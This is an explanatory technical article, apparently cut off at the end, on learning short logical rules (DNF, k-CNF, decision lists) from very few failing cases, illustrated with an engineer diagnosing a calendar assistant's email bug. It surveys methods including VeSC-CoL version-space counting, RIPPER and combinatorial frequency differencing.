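The engineer wants a short rule, but asking for the shortest one makes the problem harder, even when the rule is a single term. Each literal that the three failures share rules out some of the passing emails, and she wants the fewest literals that together rule out all 1,000. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard in general. A limit on length makes her search manageable, because she can quickly check every choice of up to five literals from 29. Checking choices of any length from 100 literals would take too long.

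When a rule has several terms, the problem stays hard even if someone has tested every possible input. In *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues gave a simpler proof that finding the DNF formula with the fewest terms is NP-complete given the complete table of passes and failures. They also showed that, under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time method can always come close to the minimum. If the learner has only lists of failing and passing cases, as the engineer does, even a rough approximation is NP-hard by Pitt and Valiant's result.

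A common shortcut, the greedy method, is to choose the term that covers the most failures, then the term that covers the most of the remaining failures, and so on. Allender and colleagues constructed a problem on which this method does badly. With 100 features, it would return 48 terms when two are enough, but the problem would have about 560 trillion failing inputs. With three failures, the greedy method always finds the fewest terms. If one term can cover all three, the method picks such a term first. If the best rule needs two terms, one of them must cover two failures, so the method picks a term that covers two, then one that covers the remaining failure.

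The number of terms also affects the running time more than the size of the table does. Given the complete table, the running time grows polynomially with the table's size and with 2 to the power k², where k is the number of terms. That power is 16 for two terms and 512 for three. The complete table has about a million rows for 20 features, but 2¹⁰⁰ for 100 features, which is too many to build. For long lists of features, people use solvers that search for small formulas without building the table. *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers* (2025) reports that researchers have built several such methods for decision trees, using constraint solvers and SAT solvers, which are general-purpose programs for logical problems.

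### Using a k-CNF formula instead

There is a classical way to avoid the hardness of k-term DNF, which is to let the learner answer in a different form. Any k-term DNF formula has an equivalent k-CNF formula, which takes one literal from each term to make a clause and includes every such choice. The candidate rule for the calendar assistant becomes

(date OR quoted message) AND (date OR NOT greeting) AND (time zone OR quoted message) AND (time zone OR NOT greeting)

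Learning a k-CNF formula is easy. The engineer starts with every possible clause of at most k literals, deletes every clause that is false for at least one failing email, and joins the rest with "and". For k = 2 and 100 features, she starts with 20,000 clauses, so this takes a fraction of a second. The method is the same as for the most specific conjunction, with clauses in place of literals.

Pitt and Valiant attribute the apparent paradox to the extra freedom that k-CNF gives the learner. A k-term DNF learner has to commit to a particular way of sorting the failures. A k-CNF learner can skip this step because it keeps any clause that is true of every failure, whatever caused each one.

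However, the resulting rule is unreadable. The four-clause version above is already harder to follow than the original, and it doesn't show that there are two separate causes. Two terms of five literals each turn into 25 clauses, and three such terms turn into 125. With few failures the rule is much longer, because clauses that fit the failures by chance survive as well. If the features are coin flips, a clause of two literals is true of all three failing emails with probability (3/4)³, or 42%, so about 8,400 clauses remain. The engineer can strike out every clause that contains one of the shared literals, since those clauses are redundant, but she still has roughly 3,700 left.

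Most of those clauses are accidental, so the formula misses nearly every new failure, as the 29-literal conjunction does. A few dozen failures would remove most of the accidental clauses if the features were coin flips. The general guarantee, which makes no assumption about how the inputs are distributed, requires far more. Liśkiewicz, Lutter and Reischuk, in *Proper Learning of k-term DNF Formulas from Satisfying Assignments*, give a formula for the number of failing cases needed, which comes to about 80 million for k = 2, 100 features and a miss rate of 10%.

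A long k-CNF formula may be acceptable for routing risky emails to a human, since software can evaluate thousands of clauses instantly, but it won't help an engineer find the bug.

The same procedure works in reverse for k-DNF. The engineer starts with every term of at most k literals, deletes any that matches a passing email, and joins the rest with "or". This makes good use of 1,000 passes, but it keeps every term the passes don't eliminate, including terms that match none of the three failures. She can drop those, but the procedure doesn't help her choose among the terms that do match a failure.

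### Several causes and only failing cases

Sometimes there are no useful passing cases, perhaps because the company keeps only the emails that users complain about. The most specific conjunction and the k-CNF method both work from failing cases alone. Neither raises a false alarm, as long as the true condition has the assumed form.

Natarajan worked out which classes of rule allow this kind of learning, and Shvaytser gave a related test for ruling classes out. The main requirement is that if two rules in the class both cover the failures, the class also contains the rule that fires exactly where both fire. The class then has a single narrowest rule that covers the failures. This rule fires only where the true rule fires, whichever rule that is, so it is safe to return.

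Conjunctions meet this requirement because joining two of them with "and" gives another conjunction, and k-CNF formulas meet it for the same reason. Two-term DNF formulas don't meet it. For example, "date OR time zone" and "quoted message OR attachment" have two terms each, but joining them with "and" gives a formula that needs four terms. In the calendar example, two terms have to cover three failures, so the engineer has to put two of the failures under the same term, and she can choose that pair in three ways. In general, none of the three resulting rules is contained in another, and without passing emails she can't tell which of them would raise false alarms.

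Liśkiewicz and colleagues note that, by Natarajan's result, neither k-DNF nor k-term DNF can be learned from failing cases alone for k of 2 or more, if the method has to return a rule of the same form, avoid all false alarms and work for any distribution of inputs. They then show that k-term DNF can be learned from failing cases alone if the inputs that satisfy the true rule are spread fairly evenly, meaning that the most likely of them is at most a fixed number of times as likely as the least likely.

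The method first learns a k-CNF formula from a batch of failing cases. Around each case, it looks for terms that are as broad as possible while firing only where the k-CNF formula does. It keeps only the 2ᵏ − 1 shortest of these (three for k = 2, seven for k = 3). Then it tries every combination of at most k of them on a second batch of failures and returns one that misses few.

This requires far too many failing cases to be practical for rare failures. For two terms, 100 features, perfectly even inputs, and a 90% chance of missing at most 10% of failures, the bound is about 20 billion failing cases. A typical problem may need far fewer, but the assumption of even inputs also fits email poorly because real features depend on each other. For example, the first email in a thread seldom quotes an earlier message, so some combinations of answers are far rarer than others.

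*DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025) describes an earlier result that allows more terms, again with only failing cases and uniformly distributed inputs. Its running time is n raised to a power that grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of terms to the allowed error. Neither result lets an engineer with three failures do without passing cases.

### What makes a rule readable

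Counting literals is the simplest way to judge how readable a rule is, but two rules with the same number of literals can differ in how easy their decisions are to explain. Cooper and colleagues define an interpretable rule as one where every decision, whether yes or no, has a reason that involves at most k features. A reason here is a set of feature values that settles the decision regardless of the other features.

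When a DNF rule predicts a failure, any term the email satisfies is a reason. When the rule predicts a pass, the reason has to rule out every term. Under the rule (date AND time zone) OR (quoted message AND NOT greeting), an email with a greeting but no date is predicted to pass, and those two facts explain the prediction. If a rule has ten terms, each about a different pair of features, explaining a predicted failure still takes two facts, but explaining a predicted pass takes ten.

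Cooper and colleagues prove that a rule meets their definition exactly when both the rule and its negation have k-DNF forms. They also show that such a rule never needs more than kᵏ terms, however many features there are. The limit is 4 terms for k = 2, 27 for k = 3 and 256 for k = 4. A person could look up the reason for any single decision in a 27-term rule but would struggle to keep the whole rule in mind. The definition therefore suits someone who has to explain why the system flagged a particular email better than it suits an engineer trying to understand the bug.

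Decision lists can fail the definition badly. To explain a decision made on the tenth line, a person may have to say why none of the nine earlier lines applied. Decision trees with at most k questions on any path always satisfy the definition, because the answers along the path are the reason for the decision.

Cooper and colleagues also propose a new form, the nested k-DNF. The learner arranges literals in a grid with k rows and k columns. To make a term, it takes zero or more literals from the left end of each row, up to k in total. For k = 2, the rows might be "date, time zone" and "quoted message, no greeting". The possible terms are "date", "quoted message", "date AND time zone", "quoted message AND no greeting", and "date AND quoted message". "Time zone" can't appear without "date", because "date" comes before it in the row. This restriction keeps the reasons for predicted passes short.

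Cooper and colleagues compared a simple heuristic for learning nested k-DNFs with CART on 11 public datasets. When reasons could involve at most two features, the nested rules were more accurate on four datasets, less accurate on five, and tied on two. When reasons could involve up to six, the trees were more accurate on nine of the 11. On the tic-tac-toe dataset, the trees reached 92.3% and the nested rules 77.6%. Learning a rule for the opposite class and reversing its answers sometimes did better, and they judge the two forms comparable overall. The nested rules were usually much smaller. On a diabetes dataset with reasons of up to four features, the trees had 15.6 leaves on average and the nested rules had 4.2 terms, although the leaves cover both answers and the terms cover only one.

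An engineer with three failures can't infer much from these scores. They measure overall accuracy, so a rule that never fires can score well when failures are rare, and the datasets had 122 to 6,167 examples. Cooper and colleagues also didn't test whether people understand nested rules faster or make fewer mistakes with them, so the claim that nested rules are easier to read rests on the definition and the rules' size.

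The engineer can get the short reasons without the new learning method, because any DNF formula with at most k terms of at most k literals each is already a nested k-DNF. If she limits her search to two terms of two literals, or three terms of three, every rule she finds will have a short reason for each predicted failure and each predicted pass.

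## Listing every short formula that fits the data

When a search returns one rule that fits three failures, the engineer can't tell how many other rules would have fitted equally well. Hsieh and Wang built a tool called VeSC-CoL (Version Space Cardinality based Concept Learning) that counts them. A short formula is worth investigating if it is the only one that fits, but if thousands fit, picking one would be a guess.

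### Version spaces

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell's work in 1978 introduced the version space, the set of rules that fit every case. Mitchell described a version space by its boundaries. One boundary consists of the narrowest rules that fit. For single terms, there is only one narrowest rule, the most specific conjunction. The other boundary consists of the broadest rules that fit, which would fire on a passing email if the engineer made them any broader. Every other rule that fits lies between the two boundaries.

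The boundaries describe a huge set compactly, but they don't show how many rules it contains. According to Hsieh and Wang, the only published way to count them was to check the candidates one by one.

A small example shows how the number changes as cases arrive. Suppose the only features are date, greeting and time zone, in that order. The code 101 means an email with a date, no greeting and a time zone. The true rule is "date AND time zone", and the engineer looks for single terms, shortest first.

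| Newest email | One-literal rules that fit | Two-literal terms that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 101, fails | date; no greeting; time zone | not needed yet |
| 100, passes | time zone | not needed yet |
| 011, passes | none | date AND time zone; no greeting AND time zone |
| 001, passes | none | date AND time zone |

After the second email, "time zone" is the only one-literal rule left, and it is wrong. The third email has a time zone but passes, which eliminates that rule. The search then moves to two-literal rules, and two of them fit. The fourth email leaves only the true rule. Finding only one rule that fits can therefore be misleading when there are few cases.

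### How VeSC-CoL searches

VeSC-CoL sorts the formulas by number of literals, then by number of terms. It starts with single literals, then tries two literals joined by "and", then two joined by "or", then three literals in one, two and three terms, and so on. At each size it counts the formulas that fit all the cases. If none fit, it moves on to the next size. If between 1 and B fit, it stops and returns them with their count, which serves as the measure of quality. B is usually the largest number of formulas the user is willing to examine.

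If more than B formulas fit, the search has failed, and allowing longer formulas is unlikely to help. Suppose one five-literal term fits and the three failing emails share 24 other literals. Adding any one of those literals gives a six-literal term that still matches all three failing emails and no passing ones, so at least 24 six-literal terms fit.

Hsieh and Wang chose this order partly because short formulas are easier to read and partly because their program handles them faster. Hsieh changed the order slightly in his doctoral thesis, *Toward Autonomous Verification Systems* (2018), by counting all formulas with the same number of literals together. A count of one then also rules out formulas of the same length with more terms.

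### Turning a case into a constraint

With three features, there are 12 terms of two literals. If 101 is a failing case, a term that covers it can't contain "no date", "greeting" or "no time zone", which leaves three terms. If 101 is a passing case, the term must contain at least one of those literals, which leaves nine. When a formula has several terms, at least one must be true for each failing case, and all must be false for each passing case.

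Wang's chapter *Learning from Limited Data in VLSI CAD* (in *Machine Learning in VLSI Computer-Aided Design*, Elfadel, Boning and Li, 2019) gives the general count. For terms of a fixed length, a passing case removes exactly as many as a failing case keeps. With 100 features and five literals per term, that number is about 75 million of the 2.4 billion possible terms. A single failing email therefore cuts the candidates to 75 million, while a single passing email cuts them only to 2.33 billion.

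VeSC-CoL can combine these constraints in two ways. One uses binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes/no questions that represent a logical condition compactly. Here each diagram represents a set of formulas, and its questions are about whether each feature is plain, negated or absent in each term. The program builds one diagram for all formulas of the current size and, for each case, a diagram for the formulas that agree with it, then intersects them all. It can count the formulas in the final diagram without listing them, because the diagram merges identical parts and the program counts each part only once. A rule about the order of terms stops it from counting "date OR time zone" and "time zone OR date" as two formulas.

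The other uses a SAT solver, which finds values that satisfy a set of logical constraints or proves that none exist. For a two-term formula over 100 features, each passing case adds 2 constraints and each failing case adds 203. A failing case would have added 10,000 if Hsieh and Wang had not given each term an extra variable that records whether the term is true of that case. Each time the solver finds a formula, the program forbids it and runs the solver again. If B is 1, two runs are enough, because the second shows whether the formula is unique.

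The two methods are slow in different cases. The time for decision diagrams grows exponentially with the number of literals. The SAT solver is slowest at the size where exactly one formula fits, because it must prove there is no second one. It is faster at larger sizes, where it soon finds two formulas and stops. Hsieh and Wang run both methods in parallel and take whichever result comes first.

For decision diagrams, speed also depends heavily on the order of the cases. In tests with 250 failures and 250 passes, processing the failures first was about 500,000 times faster for one-term formulas and 11 times faster for two terms, but about 1,800 times slower for three terms and 240,000 times slower for four. Hsieh and Wang don't know why the effect reverses.

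### What the count tells the engineer

If the program finds no formula that fits, even at the longest length it can handle, the true rule may be too long to express with the current features. In Hsieh's system for generating chip tests, this result prompts a request to the engineers for better features. A wrong label can also cause this result, so the calendar engineer should recheck her labels before writing new features.

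If too many formulas fit, the user doesn't have enough cases to choose between them. She can collect more, or start again with a different list of features if new cases are hard to get. In Hsieh's example, each round of learning requires 100 new five-minute simulations, or more than eight hours of computing, so it saves time to know beforehand that a rule is one of thousands that fit.

If the count is one, no other formula of that size in the class fits the data. The formula could still be wrong, because the real rule could be longer or use a feature that isn't on the list.

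### Experiments on random data

Hsieh and Wang tested the tool on inputs with 100 random features, where the true rule was a single term of five literals. They gave it 1,000 passing cases and 0, 1 or 2 failing ones. In every run, the true rule was the shortest term that fitted the data and the only one of its length. At lengths of six or more literals, more than one term always fitted.

Hsieh compared VeSC-CoL with CART and ID3, another tree-building algorithm, on five targets with 2 failures and 1,000 passes each. VeSC-CoL found all five targets. CART's rules contained one of the five true literals for three targets, three for another, and none for the last. ID3's rules never contained more than two. Hsieh also tested a two-term target of five literals with 6 failures and only 100 passes. VeSC-CoL found it, while CART returned three terms with 15 literals and ID3 returned three terms with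 19.

With 10,000 passes, VeSC-CoL found the true rule in every case for several harder settings:

| Features | Terms in the true rule | Longest rule tested | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 7 literals | 0 to 2 |
| 500 | 1 | 8 literals | more than 5 |
| 100 | 2 | 8 literals | more than 5 |
| 100 | 3 | 9 literals | more than 10 |

In the two- and three-term settings, every term had at least one failure that only that term could explain.

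The largest comparison in Hsieh's thesis used 100 targets, each with five literals in one, two or three terms. Each target came with as many failures as it had terms, and passes were added one at a time, up to 5,000. VeSC-CoL had found all 100 targets after about 1,000 passes, and the number it found never fell as passes were added. CART found at most 67, a number it reached only occasionally, after about 4,900 passes, and new passes often lowered its total.

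More passes don't necessarily help CART. Wang's chapter in Elfadel and colleagues describes a similar run with six-literal targets, in which VeSC-CoL found all 100 after about 1,700 passes. CART still failed on about half of them with up to 50,000 passes, and its success depended on the shape of the rule:

| Literals in each term | Targets | Correct with CART |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35 | 35 |
| 1 and 5 | 10 | 10 |
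| 2 and 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 and 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 1, 1 and 4 | 10 | 2 to 8 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 2, 2 and 2 | 10 | 0 |

Hsieh explains why trees have this trouble with so few failures. Suppose the true rule is "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)", there are two failures, and the tree splits on A first. If both failures contain A, every term the tree learns will contain A, so it can't learn "C AND D" as a separate term. If only one contains A, the tree has to learn "C AND D" on each side of the split and "B" on the side with A, which takes at least three failures. When one term is a single literal, the tree can split on that literal and learn the rest of the rule on the other side, which probably explains CART's success with the 1-and-5 targets.

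CART was also a weak baseline. With two failures and a five-literal target, about 52 literals are true of both failures, which gives only 2.6 million possible sets of five. A simple program can check every set and would get the same answer as VeSC-CoL. The solvers become more useful for formulas with several terms, since there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ pairs of four-literal terms.

CART does much better on short rules. When the targets had three literals in one or two terms, it found all 20 after about 500 passes, while VeSC-CoL took 124. With fewer than 90 passes, CART sometimes had more targets right than VeSC-CoL.

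### Mistake windows

VeSC-CoL sometimes returned a unique formula that was wrong, as in the three-feature example. Both Hsieh and Wang tracked these "mistake windows", the stretches of passing cases over which a wrong formula remained the only one. Among 20 sampled five-literal targets, the longest window lasted 48 passes. In further runs with targets of up to six literals, every window was shorter than 100 passes. Wang's chapter in Elfadel and colleagues reports a longest window of 70 passes in a run with 20 six-literal targets, and no windows after 647 passes.

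The windows occur because the search stops too early, at a wrong formula. This formula has fewer literals than the true rule, or the same number in fewer terms, and by chance no passing case has ruled it out yet. Suppose the true rule has five literals and the search returns a formula with only four of them. That formula fires on 1 in 31 passing cases, so the probability that none of the next 100 passing cases rules it out is (30/31)¹⁰⁰, or about 4%.

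Chip simulation produces few failures but many passing cases, so Hsieh recommends testing a unique formula on more passing cases. If a wrong formula fires on a fraction p of passing inputs, the probability that m random passing cases fail to rule it out is (1 − p)ᵐ. The engineer can't calculate p exactly because it also depends on the true rule, which is unknown. In a synthetic experiment the true rule is known, so we can work out why VeSC-CoL did so well.

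### Why 1,000 passes were enough

Suppose every feature is an independent fair coin flip and the true rule is a term of five literals. If a wrong five-literal term shares no features with the true rule, all five of its literals are true of a given failing case with probability 1/32, so a failing case eliminates it with probability 31/32. A passing case eliminates the wrong term only if all five of its literals are true, which happens with probability 1/32. Since (31/32)¹⁰⁹ is about 1/32, one failing case is about as likely to eliminate the wrong term as 109 passing cases together.

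Passes are less likely to remove the 950 wrong terms that contain four of the true literals and one unrelated literal. Such a term fires on a passing case only if all five of its literals hold and the missing true literal doesn't, which happens in 1 of every 62 passes. A single failure removes the term with probability 1/2, and it takes about 43 passes to reach the same probability.

After 1,000 passes and no failures, the survival chances of all 2.4 billion wrong five-literal terms add up to an expected 0.0001 survivors, so the chance that any survive is at most about 0.01%. About 60% of that expected number comes from the 950 terms with four true literals. Shorter terms fire on more passing cases, so they are even less likely to survive.

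The same calculation gives the number of passes needed before fewer than one wrong five-literal term is expected to remain:

| Failures | Passes needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 680 |
| 1 | about 580 |
| 2 | about 490 |
| 3 | about 400 |

Adding features raises these numbers only slowly. With no failures, the engineer would need about 680 passes for 100 features and 940 for 500, even though 500 features give more than 3,000 times as many possible terms. This fits Wang's (2018) observation in *Machine Learning For Feature-Based Analytics* that as the number of features grows, the user is likely to run out of computing time before running out of data.

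Longer rules require many more passing cases, because each extra literal halves the share of passing cases on which a wrong rule fires. That matters for rare failures. A five-literal rule over coin-flip features is true of 1 in 32 inputs, so 1,000 random inputs would contain about 31 failures. Hsieh and Wang generated their passes and failures separately and supplied at most two failures for this target, so their data contained few failures even though the failure itself wasn't rare.

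In the calendar example, the failure rate is 0.3%. If the features were fair coins and the cause were a single term, it would need about eight literals, since an eight-literal term is true of about 0.4% of emails. With 3 failures and 1,000 passes, about 300,000 wrong eight-literal terms would fit. The search would probably stop at seven literals and report too many matches, because about 1,750 wrong seven-literal terms would fit too. The chance that a wrong six-literal term would fit is up to about 17%, and the search would then stop at six and might return that term as the unique answer. The engineer would need about 4,300 passes, not 400, to expect fewer than one wrong eight-literal term to fit.

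### Rare features and features that occur together

Real features seldom occur in half of all inputs, as coin flips would. Suppose that tags such as "date", "time zone" and "quoted message" each occur in 5% of emails, independently of each other. A wrong rule that requires three such tags fires on only 1 email in 8,000. After a thousand passes, about 88% of the wrong three-tag rules would therefore remain, or about 143,000 of the 161,700 possible ones. With no failures, the engineer would need about 96,000 passes to bring the expected number of remaining wrong rules below one.

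Failures are much more informative in this setting. A wrong rule with three unrelated rare tags has a 1 in 8,000 chance of matching a failing email, so one failure rules out as many such rules as about 72,000 passes. After three failures, the expected number of wrong three-tag rules that still fit is about 0.04, even without any passes.

However, three failures don't rule out a rule that is too short. If the true rule is "date AND time zone AND quoted message", then "date AND time zone" also covers every failure. To eliminate the shorter rule, the engineer needs a passing email with a date and a time zone but no quoted message, and only about 1 in 420 emails fits that description. There is a 9% chance that her 1,000 passing emails include none, and each of the other two pairs has the same chance of surviving. If any pair survived, the search would stop at two literals with a wrong answer.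 Correcting the mistake would take about 420 passing emails on average, compared with 31 for a four-literal version of the coin-flip rule.

Running the search without any failing cases is particularly risky on real data. It worked in the experiments because the true rule was the only five-literal term that never fired on the passing cases. In email, many combinations never occur for reasons unrelated to failures. For example, an email with no text can't contain a date, so "no text AND date" never fires and fits any number of passing cases. A single failing case eliminates this rule, since a rule that never fires can't cover a failure.

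No amount of ordinary data can distinguish two features that always occur together. If every email with a time zone also has a video-call link and vice versa, "date AND time zone" and "date AND link" fire on exactly the same emails, so at least two formulas will always fit. If each feature in the rule always occurs together with another feature in this way, at least four will fit. With B set to 1, the search would never succeed, even though the right rule would be among the formulas it found. With B at 10, the engineer would see all the versions and could recognize that they describe the same emails. To choose between them, she would have to write an email that has one feature without the other.

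Features that usually occur together slow the search down but don't stop it. If 1% of emails have a link but no time zone, and half of those contain a date, then 1 email in 200 will eliminate "date AND link", so she would need about 200 passes, on average, to find one.

### Use on real chips

The published experiments with VeSC-CoL used randomly generated data, so they don't show how often chip features produce a unique formula. Wang says the tool was meant for chip problems such as layout defects, low manufacturing yield, and events that almost never occur in simulation. Data on these rare events typically include few or no positive cases and at least 1,000 negative ones.

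In an example from Wang's chapter in Elfadel and colleagues, engineers measured 480 slow signal paths on a manufactured chip, 350 of which their timing software had failed to predict. To find out why, they could compare the four paths that showed up first with the 21,459 that the software had wrongly flagged as slow. The data have the right form for VeSC-CoL, but the chapter uses them only to illustrate the problem.

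Hsieh's thesis includes a study of a simulated chip design, but it used CART. The study used 9,216 cases to learn which of 300 features of the design's signals led to particular events. CART found fully accurate rules for 65% of the events, and for 71% after Hsieh reran it on smaller groups of signals. Four events were so rare that random tests triggered them only once or twice in 500 tries. For these, the rules learned from all 300 features had a hit rate of zero, while those from smaller groups had hit rates of 15 to 25%.

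Since 2018, Wang's group has also worked on automating the analyst's work, such as preparing the data and judging whether a result makes sense. That year, the group founded the IEA Project, which grew out of its earlier research on applying machine learning to chip design and testing. In 2023, Wang and Zeng published a chapter on using machine learning to analyze failure patterns on wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips.

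## Searching when the data are noisy or the space is too large

VeSC-CoL returns only formulas that agree with every label, so one mislabelled email can exclude the true rule. The search also slows down sharply as formulas gain terms. Other methods allow a few exceptions, or look for one good rule without counting the rest.

Accepting exceptions also lets more wrong rules survive. In the coin-flip experiments, the wrong terms that were hardest to eliminate had four of the five true literals and fired on 1 in 62 passing cases. If the engineer allows one false alarm among 1,000 passing cases, about 17 times as many of these terms survive, and if she allows two, about 150 times as many do. That increase is acceptable when the expected number of survivors starts at 0.0001, but not for a rule as rare as the calendar bug, where about 300,000 wrong eight-literal terms would fit even if she allowed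 no false alarms.

### Greedy covering

Greedy covering builds a rule one term at a time. The standard version in *Logical settings for concept learning from incomplete examples in First Order Logic* accepts only terms that match no passing cases. A noise-tolerant version picks the term that catches the most remaining failures per false alarm. Most programs also build each term greedily, one literal at a time, because there are too many long terms to try all of them.

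This can go wrong at the first literal. Suppose the true rule is "date AND time zone", and the engineer has 3 failing and 15 passing emails:

| Emails | Date | Time zone | Attachment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | fail |
| 4 | yes | no | no | pass |
| 4 | no | yes | no | pass |
| 1 | yes | no | yes | pass |
| 1 | no | yes | yes | pass |
| 1 | no | no | yes | pass |
| 4 | no | no | no | pass |

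"Date" and "time zone" each cover the 3 failures with 5 false alarms. "Attachment" covers them with only 3 false alarms, so the greedy learner starts with it. Adding "date" leaves one false alarm, and adding "time zone" removes it. The learner returns "attachment AND date AND time zone" without ever testing the shorter rule, "date AND time zone". A fifth of the passing emails have an attachment. If attachments are equally common among future failures, the learner's rule will miss four out of five failures.

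With so few failures, this kind of accident is likely. An irrelevant feature that occurs in a fifth of emails appears in all three failures with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. Among 98 such features, the expected number that appear in all three is about 0.8. With eight failures, the expected number that appear in all eight falls to 0.0003.

RIPPER, which William Cohen published in 1995, is the standard greedy rule learner. It learns rules for the rarer class and treats the common class as the default, which suits rare failures. For each new term, it randomly assigns two thirds of the remaining cases to a growing set and one third to a pruning set. On the growing set, it adds the literal with the highest information gain,

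p × [log₂(p / (p + n)) − log₂(P / (P + N))]

where the term covers P failures and N passes before the addition, and p and n after it. It stops adding literals when the term covers no passes in the growing set. It then tries cutting literals off the end of the term and keeps the version with the highest value of (p − n) / (p + n) on the pruning set. After building the whole rule, it tries to replace or revise each term.

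With three failures, RIPPER uses about two to grow a term and one to prune it. If the one used for pruning has a different cause from the other two, no good version of the term will cover it. Pruning also can't repair the mistake in the table, because RIPPER cuts from the end and would have to remove "date" and "time zone" before "attachment".

RIPPER decides how many terms to keep by minimum description length, which adds the bits needed to state a rule to the bits needed to list its exceptions. In a simple version of this code, listing 3 failures among 1,003 emails takes 27 bits, while stating one five-literal term over 100 features takes 31, so even a perfect rule of that length takes more bits than the list. With 30 failures and 1,000 passes, the list takes about 192 bits and a rule with two five-literal terms takes only about 61. RIPPER's own code differs in detail and lets the total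 grow somewhat while it adds terms, but any learner of this type needs enough failures that listing them takes more bits than stating the rule.

### Counting every combination

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed a method that considers whole combinations of literals instead of choosing literals one at a time. It comes from combinatorial testing, in which engineers look for small combinations of settings that make software fail. They list the combinations that occur in failing tests and remove those that also occur in passing tests.

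Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2020), in *Combinatorial Methods for Explainable AI*, applied this idea to a database of animals with 16 features each, to justify classifying one tortoise as a reptile. No single feature distinguished the tortoise from non-reptiles. For example, 55.2% of non-reptiles also have no hair, and 79.2% have no feathers. No pair of features distinguished it either, but six combinations of three were unique to reptiles, including "egg-laying, not aquatic and four-legged".

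The three features that individually best separated reptiles from other animals were having four legs, having no teeth and being about the size of a cat. Some non-reptiles also have all three, so a learner that combines the strongest individual features gets a worse triple than one that checks every triple. Kuhn and colleagues write that many non-reptiles have all three features, but by their own figures only 2.1% are both toothless and four-legged. That would be two animals, since the percentages they report fit a database with 96 non-reptiles. The method had to explain only one tortoise, so even a unique triple can fail as a general rule, and any that includes "four-legged" misses snakes.

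Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) extended the method from presence and absence to frequencies. Combination frequency differencing counts how often each combination occurs in each class and looks for large differences. For the emails in the table above, some of the pairs are:

| Pair | Share of failures | Share of passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| date, time zone | 3/3 | 0/15 | 100 points |
| date, attachment | 3/3 | 1/15 | 93 points |
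| time zone, attachment | 3/3 | 1/15 | 93 points |
| date, no attachment | 0/3 | 4/15 | −27 points |

The true pair comes first even though "attachment" is the best single feature. Suppose the engineer adds a sixteenth pass that is really a mislabeled failure, with a date, a time zone and no attachment. An exact search would discard the true pair, but this search only lowers its score to 94 points, tying it with the two pairs that include "attachment". She can then reread the one email labeled as a pass that contradicts the true pair.

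Counting short combinations takes little compute. Each email has 161,700 triples of values over 100 features, so a program needs only about 162 million additions for all 1,003 emails. But the difference in frequency between failures and passes doesn't account for the base rate of failures. A pair that occurs in all 3 failures and in 2% of 1,000 passes has a difference of 98 points, yet only 3 of the 23 emails it matches are failures, so the engineer should also look at the raw counts.

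Published studies have used frequency differencing for purposes other than diagnosing a few failures. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022) applied it to physical unclonable functions, which are circuits whose tiny manufacturing differences give each chip its own responses to input bits. Their preliminary results suggest that it can find bit combinations that influence the response unusually strongly. Badorf, Durso and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning*, used it to choose which features to keep when training a model. It performed about as well as principal component analysis, a standard method that replaces the features with a few weighted sums of them, and its choices were easier to explain.

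Skewed frequencies don't necessarily indicate the cause of a model's errors. In a pilot study, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (*Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, 2025) found that skew in the data could raise or lower a model's performance, and that adding data didn't always remove the effect.

### Paying for errors and literals

An engineer can also write down what she wants from a rule as a single cost and give the problem to a general-purpose solver. Ghosh, Malioutov and Meel, in *Classification Rules in Relaxed Logical Form*, minimize

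(λ / n) × errors + ((1 − λ) / (k × m)) × literals

where n is the number of cases, k the number of clauses, m the number of available literals, and λ a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of accuracy relative to brevity.

An integer program represents each possible choice with a variable that is 0 or 1. One set of variables records which literals appear in each clause, and another records which cases the rule gets wrong. Constraints force a case's error variable to 1 whenever the chosen literals give the wrong answer for that case. With two clauses, 200 literals and 1,003 emails, this takes 3,409 variables and 5,415 constraints. The same problem can go to a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies all the mandatory constraints and maximizes the total weight of the optional ones it satisfies. Here the optional constraints would be to make no error on each case and to leave out each literal.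 Ghosh and colleagues got better performance from integer-programming solvers.

The settings matter a great deal when failures are rare. At λ = 0.5, the penalty for each literal in the calendar example equals that for 2.5 errors. A perfect rule with two literals is therefore penalized as much as 5 errors, while a rule that never fires makes only 3, so the solver returns the useless rule. At λ = 0.9, the penalty for a literal falls to that of 0.28 errors, so the solver returns the perfect rule.

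A clearer solution is to give missed failures their own weight, which Ghosh and colleagues note is a straightforward addition. The objective becomes

w × missed failures + false alarms + c × literals

A term that covers only one failure is worth adding if its false alarms plus c times its literals total less than w. If c is 1 and the engineer would accept five literals and two false alarms to explain one failure, w has to be above 7. A common choice is to give both classes equal total weight, which here means w = 333. At that weight, the solver would add almost any term to cover one more failure, so if one of the three failures is really a mislabelled pass, it will add a term just for that email.

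The weights should also reflect how the engineer collected the emails. If she kept every failure but only one pass in 100, as in the earlier example, she has to weight each false alarm about 100 times as heavily to control the number of alarms in live traffic.

Solving the full problem takes too long on large datasets, so Ghosh and colleagues learn from small batches of cases. With only three failures, a random batch of 100 emails would contain none of them 73% of the time, and the optimal rule for that batch alone would never fire. The engineer can avoid this by putting all three failures in every batch. Ghosh and colleagues also speed up the search by letting some variables take fractional values and then rounding every nonzero literal variable up to 1. The resulting rule may not be optimal and may contain extra literals.

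Their rules also allow conditions of the form "at least 2 of these 3 features", as in a medical checklist. This helps with noisy tags, because a failing email can still match if one tag is missing. But it also enlarges the rule class, so more rules will fit three failures by chance.

Two related approaches make a similar trade-off in different ways. Bayesian rule sets replace the penalty per literal with a prior probability that favors a few short terms. With only three failures, that prior strongly influences which rule is selected. *Box Drawings for Learning with Imbalanced Data* (Goh and Rudin, 2014) addresses rare positives with numerical features. It draws boxes around groups of positives, using either an integer program that balances accuracy on the two classes or a faster approximation that groups the positives first and then adjusts each side of each box.

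### Explaining only some of the failures

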